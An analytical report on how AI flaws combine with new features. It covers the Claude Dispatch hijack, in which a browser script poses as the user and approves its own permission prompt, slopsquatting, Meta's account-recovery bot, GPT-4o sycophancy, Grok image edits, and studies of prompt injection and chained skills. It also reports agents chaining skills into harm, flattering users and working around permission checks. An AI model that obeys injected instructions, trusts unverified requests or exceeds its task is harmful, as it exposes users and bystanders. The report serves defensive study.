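Anthropic recognised this risk in *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, which warns that a manipulated instruction could set off a chain of actions on the computer that are hard or impossible to undo. It advises people to connect the two devices only if they are comfortable with everything the agents could do, not just what they intend the agents to do.

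The warning is about instructions from a phone. Gal Weizman, a researcher at the device security company Forever Security, showed in *ThisBash Escape* in November 2026 that instructions could also come from a web page. He found that Dispatch accepted commands from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, the Claude website, although the site showed no link to Dispatch. A browser extension that could control the site could therefore give the desktop agent orders that looked as if the user had typed them.

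In Weizman's test, a script in the web page asked Claude to install unfamiliar software. When Claude hesitated, the script sent a reassuring message in the user's name, and Claude went ahead. The software only opened the computer's calculator. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the same step could have stolen files or installed a hidden way back into the computer with the permissions Claude had.

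Claude asked for approval before it acted, but the request appeared in the web page the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow". According to Anthropic's documentation, Dispatch forwards such requests to the user and refuses any that go unanswered for ten minutes. These measures protect users who are away from their desks, unless an attacker answers first.

The attack works only if the user is signed in to both the website and the desktop program, Dispatch is turned on, the computer is awake, and the user has an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. The extension could be malicious from the start, or an attacker could take over an honest one through a bad update or a security flaw. Such an extension could already read the user's chats and act in their name on the website. With Dispatch, it could also run programs on the computer.

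A model that never made mistakes would have prevented the file leak, but not necessarily the Dispatch problem. It would have ignored the hidden text in the property document, so no file would have left Cowork. But it would have had no sure way of knowing that a message in the user's own session came from someone else. A more cautious model might have refused to install the software, so Claude's readiness to trust an unverified request contributed. Still, a good part of the fault lies in Dispatch itself, which treated a logged-in web page as proof that the user had given the order.

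For the same reason, the Cowork repair would not have stopped this attack. It rejects credentials that belong to someone else, but the extension used the user's own. Dispatch needed evidence that a person had approved the command, in a place a web page could not reach.

Forever Security has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells security products and concludes that companies should govern their employees' browser extensions and AI agents. Its account of the basic flaw still looks sound. The researchers say Anthropic accepted their report as valid and had already found the same issue internally.

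Some of the wider claims have less support. The researchers tested the attack on a single computer. They argue that an extension on someone's home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but they have not demonstrated this. They have seen personal accounts with Dispatch turned on at their customers' workplaces. They also say that Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but they have not published a test of either. In June, Anthropic began letting companies require employees to verify a device before using it to control a Claude Code session remotely. That setting is for company accounts, so it would not cover a personal account on a work laptop.

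### Did Anthropic retire Dispatch?

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted the report on 19 May and closed it as a duplicate of its own finding. The researchers also say the company told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch and was aiming for the end of that month. Weizman published on 4 November and wrote that attackers could still exploit the flaw.

The retirement does not seem to have happened on schedule. On 23 August, three months after Anthropic accepted the report, its help page still offered Dispatch to anyone with a Pro or Max plan. By 7 November, Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users but told existing ones that they could "keep using it for now". Its release notes up to 12 November do not mention a retirement, and on 2 December its documentation still explained how to start a Dispatch task. The documentation could be out of date, so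 it does not prove that Dispatch still works, but Anthropic has not announced a shutdown.

Closing Dispatch to new users stopped the number of exposed people from growing but did not protect those who had already turned it on. The help page those users would consult does not mention the flaw. The Hacker News reports that the researchers advise users to turn off cross-device Dispatch unless they need it, and to treat browser extensions as carefully as any other software on the computer.

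## Do flaws other than prompt injection grow in the same way?

Most of the cases so far began with text that an attacker hid in a document or web page, but other tolerated flaws have also become more dangerous after a developer added a feature. For excessive agreement and invented software packages, the evidence comes mostly from experiments. Two other cases, a support chatbot that could reset passwords and an image editor on a social network, affected thousands of people within weeks.

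### Excessive agreement and memory

A user can dismiss a chatbot's flattery in a single chat. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, for some time before April 2025, but none of its launch tests measured it.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

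The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch to get a feel for it, reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns.

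Asking users whether they like an answer is a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to like being flattered and flattery can therefore raise the score. The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, and no malicious user was involved here. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

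Memory's role in the episode is uncertain. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, user feedback and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Its explanation focused mostly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that stored information had made the effects worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

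The GPT-4o update is therefore a poor example of a new feature making an unchanged flaw more dangerous. The training made the flaw worse, and OpenAI responded by restoring the old model rather than switching off memory. Testing the effect of memory requires keeping the model fixed and varying only the information it is given about the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with 38 American students. For two weeks the students used a chatbot built for the study in place of their usual one, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything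 wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human judges 81.5 per cent of the time.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The table shows how often each model gave sycophantic answers without context, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the researchers added the history or the profile.

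| Model | No context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Three of the models gave uncritical answers much more often when they had a profile of the user. Gemini excused the user in under a third of cases without the profile and in roughly three quarters with it.

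The results don't give much support to the idea that a model flatters people more because it knows them. The students rated how accurately two of the models had guessed their personalities, and those ratings had no significant link to how sycophantic the advice was. Three of the five models also became more agreeable when the researchers filled their input with unrelated factual conversations that contained nothing about the student. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information in the profile.

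In their separate test on political topics, knowing the user did matter. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini slanted their explanations towards a student's politics only when they had worked out what those politics were. The shift was between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale.

Memory can thus combine several influences, and a test has to vary them separately to tell which one is responsible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sets up such an experiment with invented users. It varies whether the profile supplied with a request matches the person asking, and whether the earlier conversation is personal or purely analytical.

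The laboratory evidence that memory can increase sycophancy is fairly good but harder to apply to real products. Jain and colleagues built their own memory system because commercial ones can't be tested this way, and OpenAI or Google may select and phrase memories differently. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, suggests that the effect can be avoided.

There is little evidence of harm from this combination. Jain and colleagues cite two cases reported by *The New York Times*. In one, a man became convinced over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and was a real-life superhero. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. The researchers present these as extreme cases in which sycophancy may have played a part, and do not attribute either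 to stored memory.

### Invented packages and code execution

Programmers usually use packages, which are ready-made bundles of code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code will sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. In a chat window this is usually a small nuisance, because the programmer tries to install the package, gets an error message and looks for another.

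An invented package name goes from a nuisance to a security threat if an attacker registers it. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. In what security researchers call *slopsquatting*, an attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note which package names it makes up, and publish malicious code under those names. The next programmer who tries to install one of these packages at the model's suggestion gets no error, because the package now exists.

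Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to questions from Stack Overflow and questions written by a model. They then compared the package names in the code with lists of real ones. Commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they named, and open models 21.7 per cent. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

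An attacker needs invented package names that will come up again, and many do. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025) reports that 43 per cent of invented names recurred across repeated queries. Names were less likely to recur between models, since 81 per cent of them each appeared in the output of only one model.

Two years later the flaw had barely changed in commercial models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. He checked every suspicious name against the live registries and found that each model had invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages it named. The best model of 2024 had invented 3.59 per cent. The improvement was in open models. DeepSeek's, the only open model tested, now had a rate similar to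 the commercial ones.

Coding agents do change who installs the package. In the attack that both studies describe, the model suggests a name and a developer installs it, with a chance to check it first, though they may not. An agent chooses the name and runs the install command itself, and the malicious code then runs with whatever access the agent has. The error message for a nonexistent package also becomes less useful as a warning, because the agent can try another name and the user may never learn that it guessed.

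An agent can check that a package exists before installing it, but this misses many mistakes. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the bad package names they flagged already existed on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. An existence check would have approved all of these, so the researchers had to add a second program that judges a package by its name and registry record.

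Some of their examples, such as "pil" and "faiss", show how correct code can lead an agent to install the wrong package. A Python program loads the image library Pillow by writing "import PIL", but the install command needs the name "Pillow". Churilov counted names like "pil" as inventions when a model offered them as something to install, but not when they appeared only inside working code, because the installer fetches whatever package has that exact name. An agent that runs the program, sees that "PIL" is missing and tries to install "pil" would be downloading a stranger's package.

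Claude's sandbox would limit what such a package could reach, but it would not block the download, because its allowlist has to include PyPI and npm, the sites that would host the package.

This evidence doesn't prove that agents make the problem worse overall. An agent can also search a registry or read a project's documentation before it picks a package name, which most of the models in these experiments could not do. Churilov excluded such agents from his study because looking things up might eliminate the invented names, so his rates may not apply to agents. Neither he nor Raj and Sahu measured how often an agent installs a package that it made up.

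Attackers do not seem to have exploited the flaw on a large scale. Within about six months, real packages appeared under 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study. One contained malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect 22 of the others, and some of those may belong to researchers or defenders who registered the names to keep attackers from using them. He also found that the models were still suggesting at least 23 names previously used for malware.

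Churilov's list of names had been accidentally public for those six months, so he could test whether publishing such a list attracts attackers. The published names were registered no more often than the others, but the groups were so small that he could have detected only a large effect.

Between 2.2 and 3.4 per cent of the models' answers contained an invented package, and someone later registered about 1 per cent of the invented names. If every name came up equally often, roughly two to four answers in 10,000 would point to a package that a stranger had since created, though most of those packages may be harmless. But some names come up more often than others. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up about 42 per cent of all invented mentions. An attacker who could register a few of the most common names would reach far more people than the average suggests. PyPI already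 blocks some of them. When Churilov sent the registry an earlier version of his list, its security team replied that an outsider could register only 41 of the Python names.

The causal chain is easy to follow, but none of these studies documents a victim, and nobody has measured how much letting agents install packages adds to the risk.

### Unverified requests and account recovery

Support staff have always had to decide whether the person asking for help owns the account, and criminals exploit this by posing as the owner. A chatbot that cannot verify ownership has the same weakness. As long as the chatbot can only explain how to recover an account, an impostor can do little harm, because the instructions are available to anyone.

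Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported good results from using AI in account recovery, with the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada up by more than 30 per cent in relative terms that year. In March 2026 the company widely released its AI support assistant, which could take actions such as resetting passwords as well as give advice. Meta (2026) promised "a solution — not just a suggestion". At first, Meta offered the assistant to people locked out of Facebook or Instagram only in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

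Within weeks, strangers were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the victim's home town. The attacker asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the message in the video, a polite request of a few short sentences with no attempt to confuse the model.

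Attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, found a notice Meta filed in Maine showing that it had notified at least 20,225 people. The takeovers had begun around 17 April. An intruder could read a victim's private messages and post in the victim's name.

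The total may include some people whose accounts were never stolen. In a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta called its count of 37 people in that state an upper bound because some of them might have reset their own passwords.

Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. But Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, the month of the wide release.

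Meta and its critics disagree about what failed. In its letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta says that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code, which failed to compare the address the attacker supplied with the one on file. Much of the press coverage described hackers tricking a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the chatbot to a human support worker who is too eager to help.

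A model that never made mistakes would have noticed the mismatch and refused if it could see the address on file. But if it could only pass the new address to the recovery system and rely on that system to check it, even a perfect model would have sent the code. Meta's letter suggests that the model could only pass the address on, which would make the case closer to an ordinary software bug than to a flaw in the model. Meta's planned repair also fits this reading, since it concerns the missing address check and not the model's training. There is no evidence that Meta knew about the bug when it launched the tool.

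Even so, the harm depended on the new power, since the same request would have achieved nothing if the assistant could only give advice. Meta also chose to put a conversational system in front of a process where one mistaken approval gives away the whole account. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection and concluded that a support bot should not be able to hand over an account in a single step.

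Attackers could still request a reset for accounts with two-factor authentication, but they could not get in without a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. This protection worked because it did not depend on the chatbot or the faulty check.

### Weak image safeguards and one-click editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where it replies to posts in public. News reports in May 2025 described people replying to women's photos and asking Grok to remove the women's clothes. Grok usually did not produce full nudity, but it posted versions of the photos with the women in bikinis or underwear. In August, xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked American regulators to investigate.

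So the weakness was public for more than half a year before the mass misuse. Each picture could already humiliate the person in it, but the total harm was smaller then, mainly because fewer people were making such pictures.

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit images on the platform with Grok. They could pick a stranger's photo and type the change they wanted, and the person who had posted it had no say. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *The New York Times* counted about 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the following nine days, compared with roughly 312,000 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of these 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

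The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a higher estimate. It used an AI tool to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. From this, it estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The two estimates are closer than they look because the group covered a slightly longer period and counted sexualised pictures of anyone, not only women. Its definition included people in swimwear and other revealing clothing. The group did not examine the requests behind the pictures, so its total does not show how many depicted real people who had not consented.

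The feature is strongly linked to the harm, but the figures don't show how much of the harm the button caused. Grok's safeguards were already weak before December, but the number of images rose about fourteenfold around the turn of the year. However, Musk's post and the publicity that followed also drew people in, and users could still request an edit the old way, by tagging Grok in a reply.

X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Even if those measures had gaps, X could have taken them before the launch. Prompt injection has no known complete fix, whereas xAI could have refused a whole category of edits at any time.

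### Harm without an attacker

A reviewer used to prompt injection will look for an outsider who wants something and ask what the model's access would let that person do. This works reasonably well for invented packages and account recovery. It would miss sycophancy altogether, because a user can be harmed by the answer to an ordinary question without any attacker being involved. The reviewer would have to measure the share of normal conversations that go wrong instead of an attack success rate, and even a tiny share matters in a product of ChatGPT's size. If the GPT-4o update had led one weekly user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, that would have been 5,000 people in a week.

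Grok had many malicious users, but looking for new access would not have revealed the danger there either. The photos were already public and Grok could already edit them, so the worst a single request could do was much the same before and after the button appeared. The harm grew because far more people made the request. Estimating the damage from one failure is very useful for judging an agent with access to a mailbox, but it helps little with a feature like this. It is more useful to estimate how many people will use the feature, and for what, once it takes one click.

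The Grok and Meta cases also differ from most prompt injection in who gets hurt. A hijacked email assistant harms its own user, who could in principle notice and refuse. The woman in the photo and the owner of the Instagram account were not part of the conversation. Asking the user to approve each action, a common safeguard for agents, would not have protected them, because the user was causing the harm.

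## Why do separate checks miss dangerous combinations?

Suppose a company bans any add-on that can both read private files and send data over the internet, because it could steal files. A user of the company's agent installs a research assistant that reads files but cannot go online, and a helper that calls web services but cannot open files. A reviewer who applies the rule to each add-on will correctly pass both. But the agent can use both add-ons, so it can read a file with one and send it out with the other. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to argue that reviewers should apply such rules to the whole installed set.

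Checking each add-on more carefully would not help, because neither has a fault to find. A leak takes two abilities, and each add-on lacks a different one, so "cannot leak files" is true of each add-on but not of the two together. Some other properties do carry over from parts to a whole. For example, if ten parts each weigh less than a kilogram, together they weigh less than ten kilograms.

A dangerous combination often consists of two features and a tolerated flaw. An agent that can read files and use the web has no reason to send a file anywhere until a hidden instruction, or its own mistake, gives it one. One team could review the file reader, another the web helper, and a third could measure prompt injection. Each team could do its job well without anyone examining the features and the flaw together.

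### The arithmetic

A product with n features has n(n−1)/2 pairs of features, since each feature can pair with n−1 others and this counts every pair twice. It has 2ⁿ subsets of features, since each feature is either in a subset or out of it. Ten features make 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets. Twenty make 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Adding a twenty-first feature creates 20 new pairs and doubles the number of subsets, but a company that reviews features separately will do only one more review.

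Small risks also accumulate over many combinations. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) approximates the chance that at least one of N possible paths through a system's features causes harm as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the average probability of harm per path. With 190 pairs and a risk of one in a thousand for each, that is about 17 per cent. The formula treats the paths as independent, which real failures seldom are.

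To find out whether any subset of features can both read files and send data, a reviewer only needs to list what the full set can do, rather than check every subset. This works for questions about access because adding a feature doesn't normally take an ability away. It fails when the harm depends on the order in which the agent uses the features, or on one feature weakening a safeguard that another relies on.

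### The Therac-25: a bug that used to blow fuses

Engineers learned this before AI agents existed. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the Canadian state-owned company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The standard study of the accidents is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

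The computer on an earlier model, the Therac-20, was mostly a convenience. Separate circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical locks kept the machine from running in a dangerous state. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it left out some of this hardware and relied more on software, including routines from the older machines.

The software had a bug. If an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly, one part of the program could register the change while another missed it. The machine could then fire a beam that did not match the position of the equipment in front of it.

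In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. It often stopped like this, which had only been an inconvenience before, so she pressed the key to continue. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later, and a second patient died after the same error in April.

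Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, heard about the problem and wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 had it too. Whenever a new class of students started using that machine, it blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, and then worked normally for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting settings were triggering the same bug. Leveson and Turner write that the error was "just a nuisance" on this machine, because its protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on each time.

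So the same error was harmless in one machine and lethal in the other, and nobody could have told whether it was dangerous by examining the faulty code alone. AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, left out any that remained, and did not examine the code. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

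AECL then tried to fix the machine one part at a time. It blamed an overdose in July 1985 on a faulty switch, changed the switch, and told users that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement in safety. Four of the six overdoses happened after that. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

The bug was not strictly a tolerated flaw, because AECL didn't know about it. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't even know that the two machines shared routines. AECL had also removed a safeguard, whereas most of the AI cases involve a new ability. But removing a safeguard has the same effect, and a launch review that looks only at additions would miss it. An old safeguard may be hiding flaws that nobody has written down. It may also be less independent than it looks. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*,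 some thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

### The 737 MAX: more power, one sensor

MCAS, a software function on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing first designed it for a tight turn at high speed, then modified it to act at low speeds as well. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the review by an international panel that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up, describes how MCAS went from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

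MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Sensors sometimes fail, and a wrong reading matters much less if the software that uses it can move the aircraft only a little. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air 737 MAX into a steep dive, and all 189 people on board died, according to AIN (2019). A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019).

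When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, US rules require it to reassess only the parts it has changed and any parts that those changes affect. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, which worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects or with how systems and people interact. Because the rule covers affected parts, it should in principle catch dangerous combinations, but only if someone first realises that a part is affected.

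Not everyone who needed to realise this had the information. AIN (2020) reports that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the US Transportation Department's Inspector General that they did not. According to The Columbian, an FAA report after the first crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it might interact with other systems. A later audit, covered in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, found that FAA guidance did not adequately address adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

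Separate checks are still useful. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including maintenance and the crew's actions. JATR notes that airliners had only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and credits the FAA's certification process with a major part in that record. Its members wanted to keep the checks on individual changes and add an assessment of how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, with more effort where the effect is larger.

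### How many pairs of add-ons are risky?

Wang and colleagues tried to count risky pairs on ClawHub, a public registry of skills, which can include both instructions and code. Their tool, SkillReact, searched 1,520 skills for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files, handling passwords or sending data. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of these abilities.

More than half of the skills contained a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22 per cent, the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

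Most of these alarms were false. The tool reacted to words as well as code, so a skill whose description said "no API keys needed" might be marked as handling keys. A human auditor checked 200 of the matches. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of all matches were real risks, with a range of 11 to 27 per cent. The combination of reading files and sending data, by far the most common, was a real risk in only two of the 20 cases checked.

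This suggests that about 4 per cent of the pairs, or some 8,600, are risky, if a pair's matches tend to be right or wrong together. That is still a lot for a skill-by-skill check to miss. But the estimate relies on a single auditor, who saw two AI models' verdicts before reaching a verdict.

A risky pair also does nothing until an agent uses it. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models access to such a pair and asked them to download and run an unknown program. Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for both steps in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one. Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

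They then gave six models from other developers the same request and varied which skills the models could see. The models agreed 17 times out of 18 with no skills and only 11 times out of 18 with the risky pair. So the pair did not make them more willing, though these models could only answer in text, with no tools. The experiment separates what an agent can do, which depends on its installed skills, from whether it does it, which depends on the model's behaviour. An openly suspicious request is a poor test of that behaviour, however, because an agent with a dangerous combination of features can do harm while carrying out a request that looks ordinary.

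### Agents with one skill and with two

Xie and colleagues ran three tests comparing agents that had one skill with agents that had two. They used simulated environments where the researchers could check what the agent had changed.

In the first, one skill could only look things up and the other could only act, for example by changing who had access to something. Across nine models and 150 cases, agents with just the lookup skill never caused the harm, and agents with just the action skill caused it 1.4 per cent of the time. Agents with both skills caused it 33.6 per cent of the time on average, even though the request did not tell them to chain the skills.

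The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the exact target that the lookup skill had found, which an agent with only one skill could hardly do. The more useful result is that agents so often connected the two skills unprompted. Telling them to connect the skills raised the average only to 35.9 per cent.

The second test makes a fairer comparison, because the agent could do the harm in both conditions. Xie and colleagues gave five models 401 chances each to install a harmful skill. The models did so 1.1 per cent of the time on average, but 83.9 per cent of the time when a separate security-review skill had first given its approval. The models trusted a claim they could not check, and a feature meant to improve security made that flaw worse.

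In the third test, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and human resources. They approved 15.7 per cent of them when the background material was unrelated, and 34.0 per cent when another skill had supplied advice that sounded like permission but was not. More than half of this increase did not come from combining skills, since ordinary background about the request raised approvals to 27.0 per cent by itself.

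Five models took all three tests. The table shows their rates of harmful outcomes with both skills present. For the third test, it also gives the rate with unrelated background.

| Model | Acted on a target it had looked up | Installed a harmful skill after an endorsement | Approved risky requests (unrelated background → advice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
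| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |

Opus 4.5 never fell for the first combination and always fell for the second. A developer who had run only the first test would have badly misjudged how safe the model was with two skills. The simulations left out the permission prompts and access limits that a real product might have, so the rates do not carry over directly.

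### Harmless steps in a harmful order

The order of an agent's actions can be dangerous even when the agent uses only ordinary tools. An agent might compress a document to save space, delete the original because a copy exists, and later clear out old archives. Each step is routine, but together they delete every copy of the document.

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks of this kind, each two to six steps long, in which a malicious user leads the agent to a harmful last step. Across eight models, including GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time on average, after up to three attempts at the last step.

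Not all of that comes from the sequence. When Li and colleagues made the final request without the earlier steps in 390 of the cases, it succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, against 95.1 per cent with the full sequence. So in most cases the agent would have done the harmful thing anyway. Even the 22-point difference may overstate the sequence's effect, because the request without the earlier steps got only one attempt.

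The attackers also had advantages that an outsider would lack. They knew what tools and data the agent had, and they inserted the earlier steps into the conversation as if the agent had already taken them, instead of persuading it to carry them out. In a smaller test with real file and browser tools, where attackers had to discover the data, prepared sequences worked 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for improvised attacks on the same 32 tasks.

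Asking the model to watch for such sequences helped only briefly. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harm of each action in light of the whole conversation. This cut the success rate on the first attempt from 87.4 to 58.6 per cent, but the rate was back up to 86.7 per cent by the third attempt.

### What skill scanners catch

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection in their paper *CompoSkill*. They set up agents for 76 jobs in fields such as law, medicine and finance, using popular ClawHub skills that had each passed the registry's safety audit. They wrote 380 work tasks, each in a clean version and two versions with injected instructions, for 1,140 in all. In the injected version that was harder for the attacker, the injected text read like a normal business request and named no skills, so the agent had to work out which ones to use.

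Across four models on two agent platforms, the attacker's success rate in this version ranged from 12.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 45.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, both on the OpenClaw platform. Stealing data was the easiest goal, with a success rate of up to 71.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not run the same injections with one of the skills missing, so these figures don't separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of the combination.

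Liu and colleagues also tested three scanners that inspect skills one at a time, including products from Cisco and NVIDIA, on skills that had already passed one audit. Without a scanner, agents passed sensitive material along a complete chain of skills in 63.2 per cent of cases. When they removed every skill that a scanner flagged, the rate fell to between 31.6 and 40.8 per cent, depending on the scanner. Separate checks therefore prevented between a third and a half of the dangerous chains. The remaining chains consisted entirely of skills that the scanner had approved.

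Adding skills to a chain made attacks more successful only up to a point. In a test with DeepSeek-V4 on the other platform, Nanobot, attacks succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time with two skills and 55.4 per cent with three. The rate rose because a middle step, such as formatting a report, made the sequence look more like normal work. It fell to 37.8 per cent with four skills and 21.8 per cent with six, as the agent had more chances to go wrong. Counting only pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, therefore misses some of the most effective combinations. If the pattern holds for other agents, a reviewer with twenty features could start with the 1,330 pairs and triples instead of the million subsets.

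## How can a reviewer find dangerous combinations before launch?

A product may have too many combinations of even two or three features to test in depth, so reviewers have to choose which ones to test. Their methods for choosing range from a one-page table to a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for the conditions under which a system could cause harm.

### A table of flaws against features

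A reviewer can start by listing the known flaws down the side of a table and the product's features along the top. Each cell then holds the worst plausible result of combining the two. For an invented assistant with four features, the table might look like this:

| | Memory | Web browsing | Code execution | File access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A planted instruction returns in every later chat | Any website can give the model orders | Hidden text runs a program | Hidden text exposes or damages a whole folder |
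| Invented facts | A false detail about the user persists | A false claim appears with a real page as its source | The agent installs a package that a stranger registered | A made-up figure replaces a correct one |
| Excessive agreement | The model criticises the user less often | The model finds only pages that support the user | The model runs a risky command because the user insists | The model saves a flawed contract as final |
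| Exceeding the task | The model records things the user never meant to keep | The model submits a form nobody asked for | The model works around a permission check | The model deletes files it considers unnecessary |
| Trusting an unverified request | A false claim of authority becomes a standing fact | A page posing as technical support gets its way | A pasted setup step copies credentials | A message in the user's name obtains her documents |

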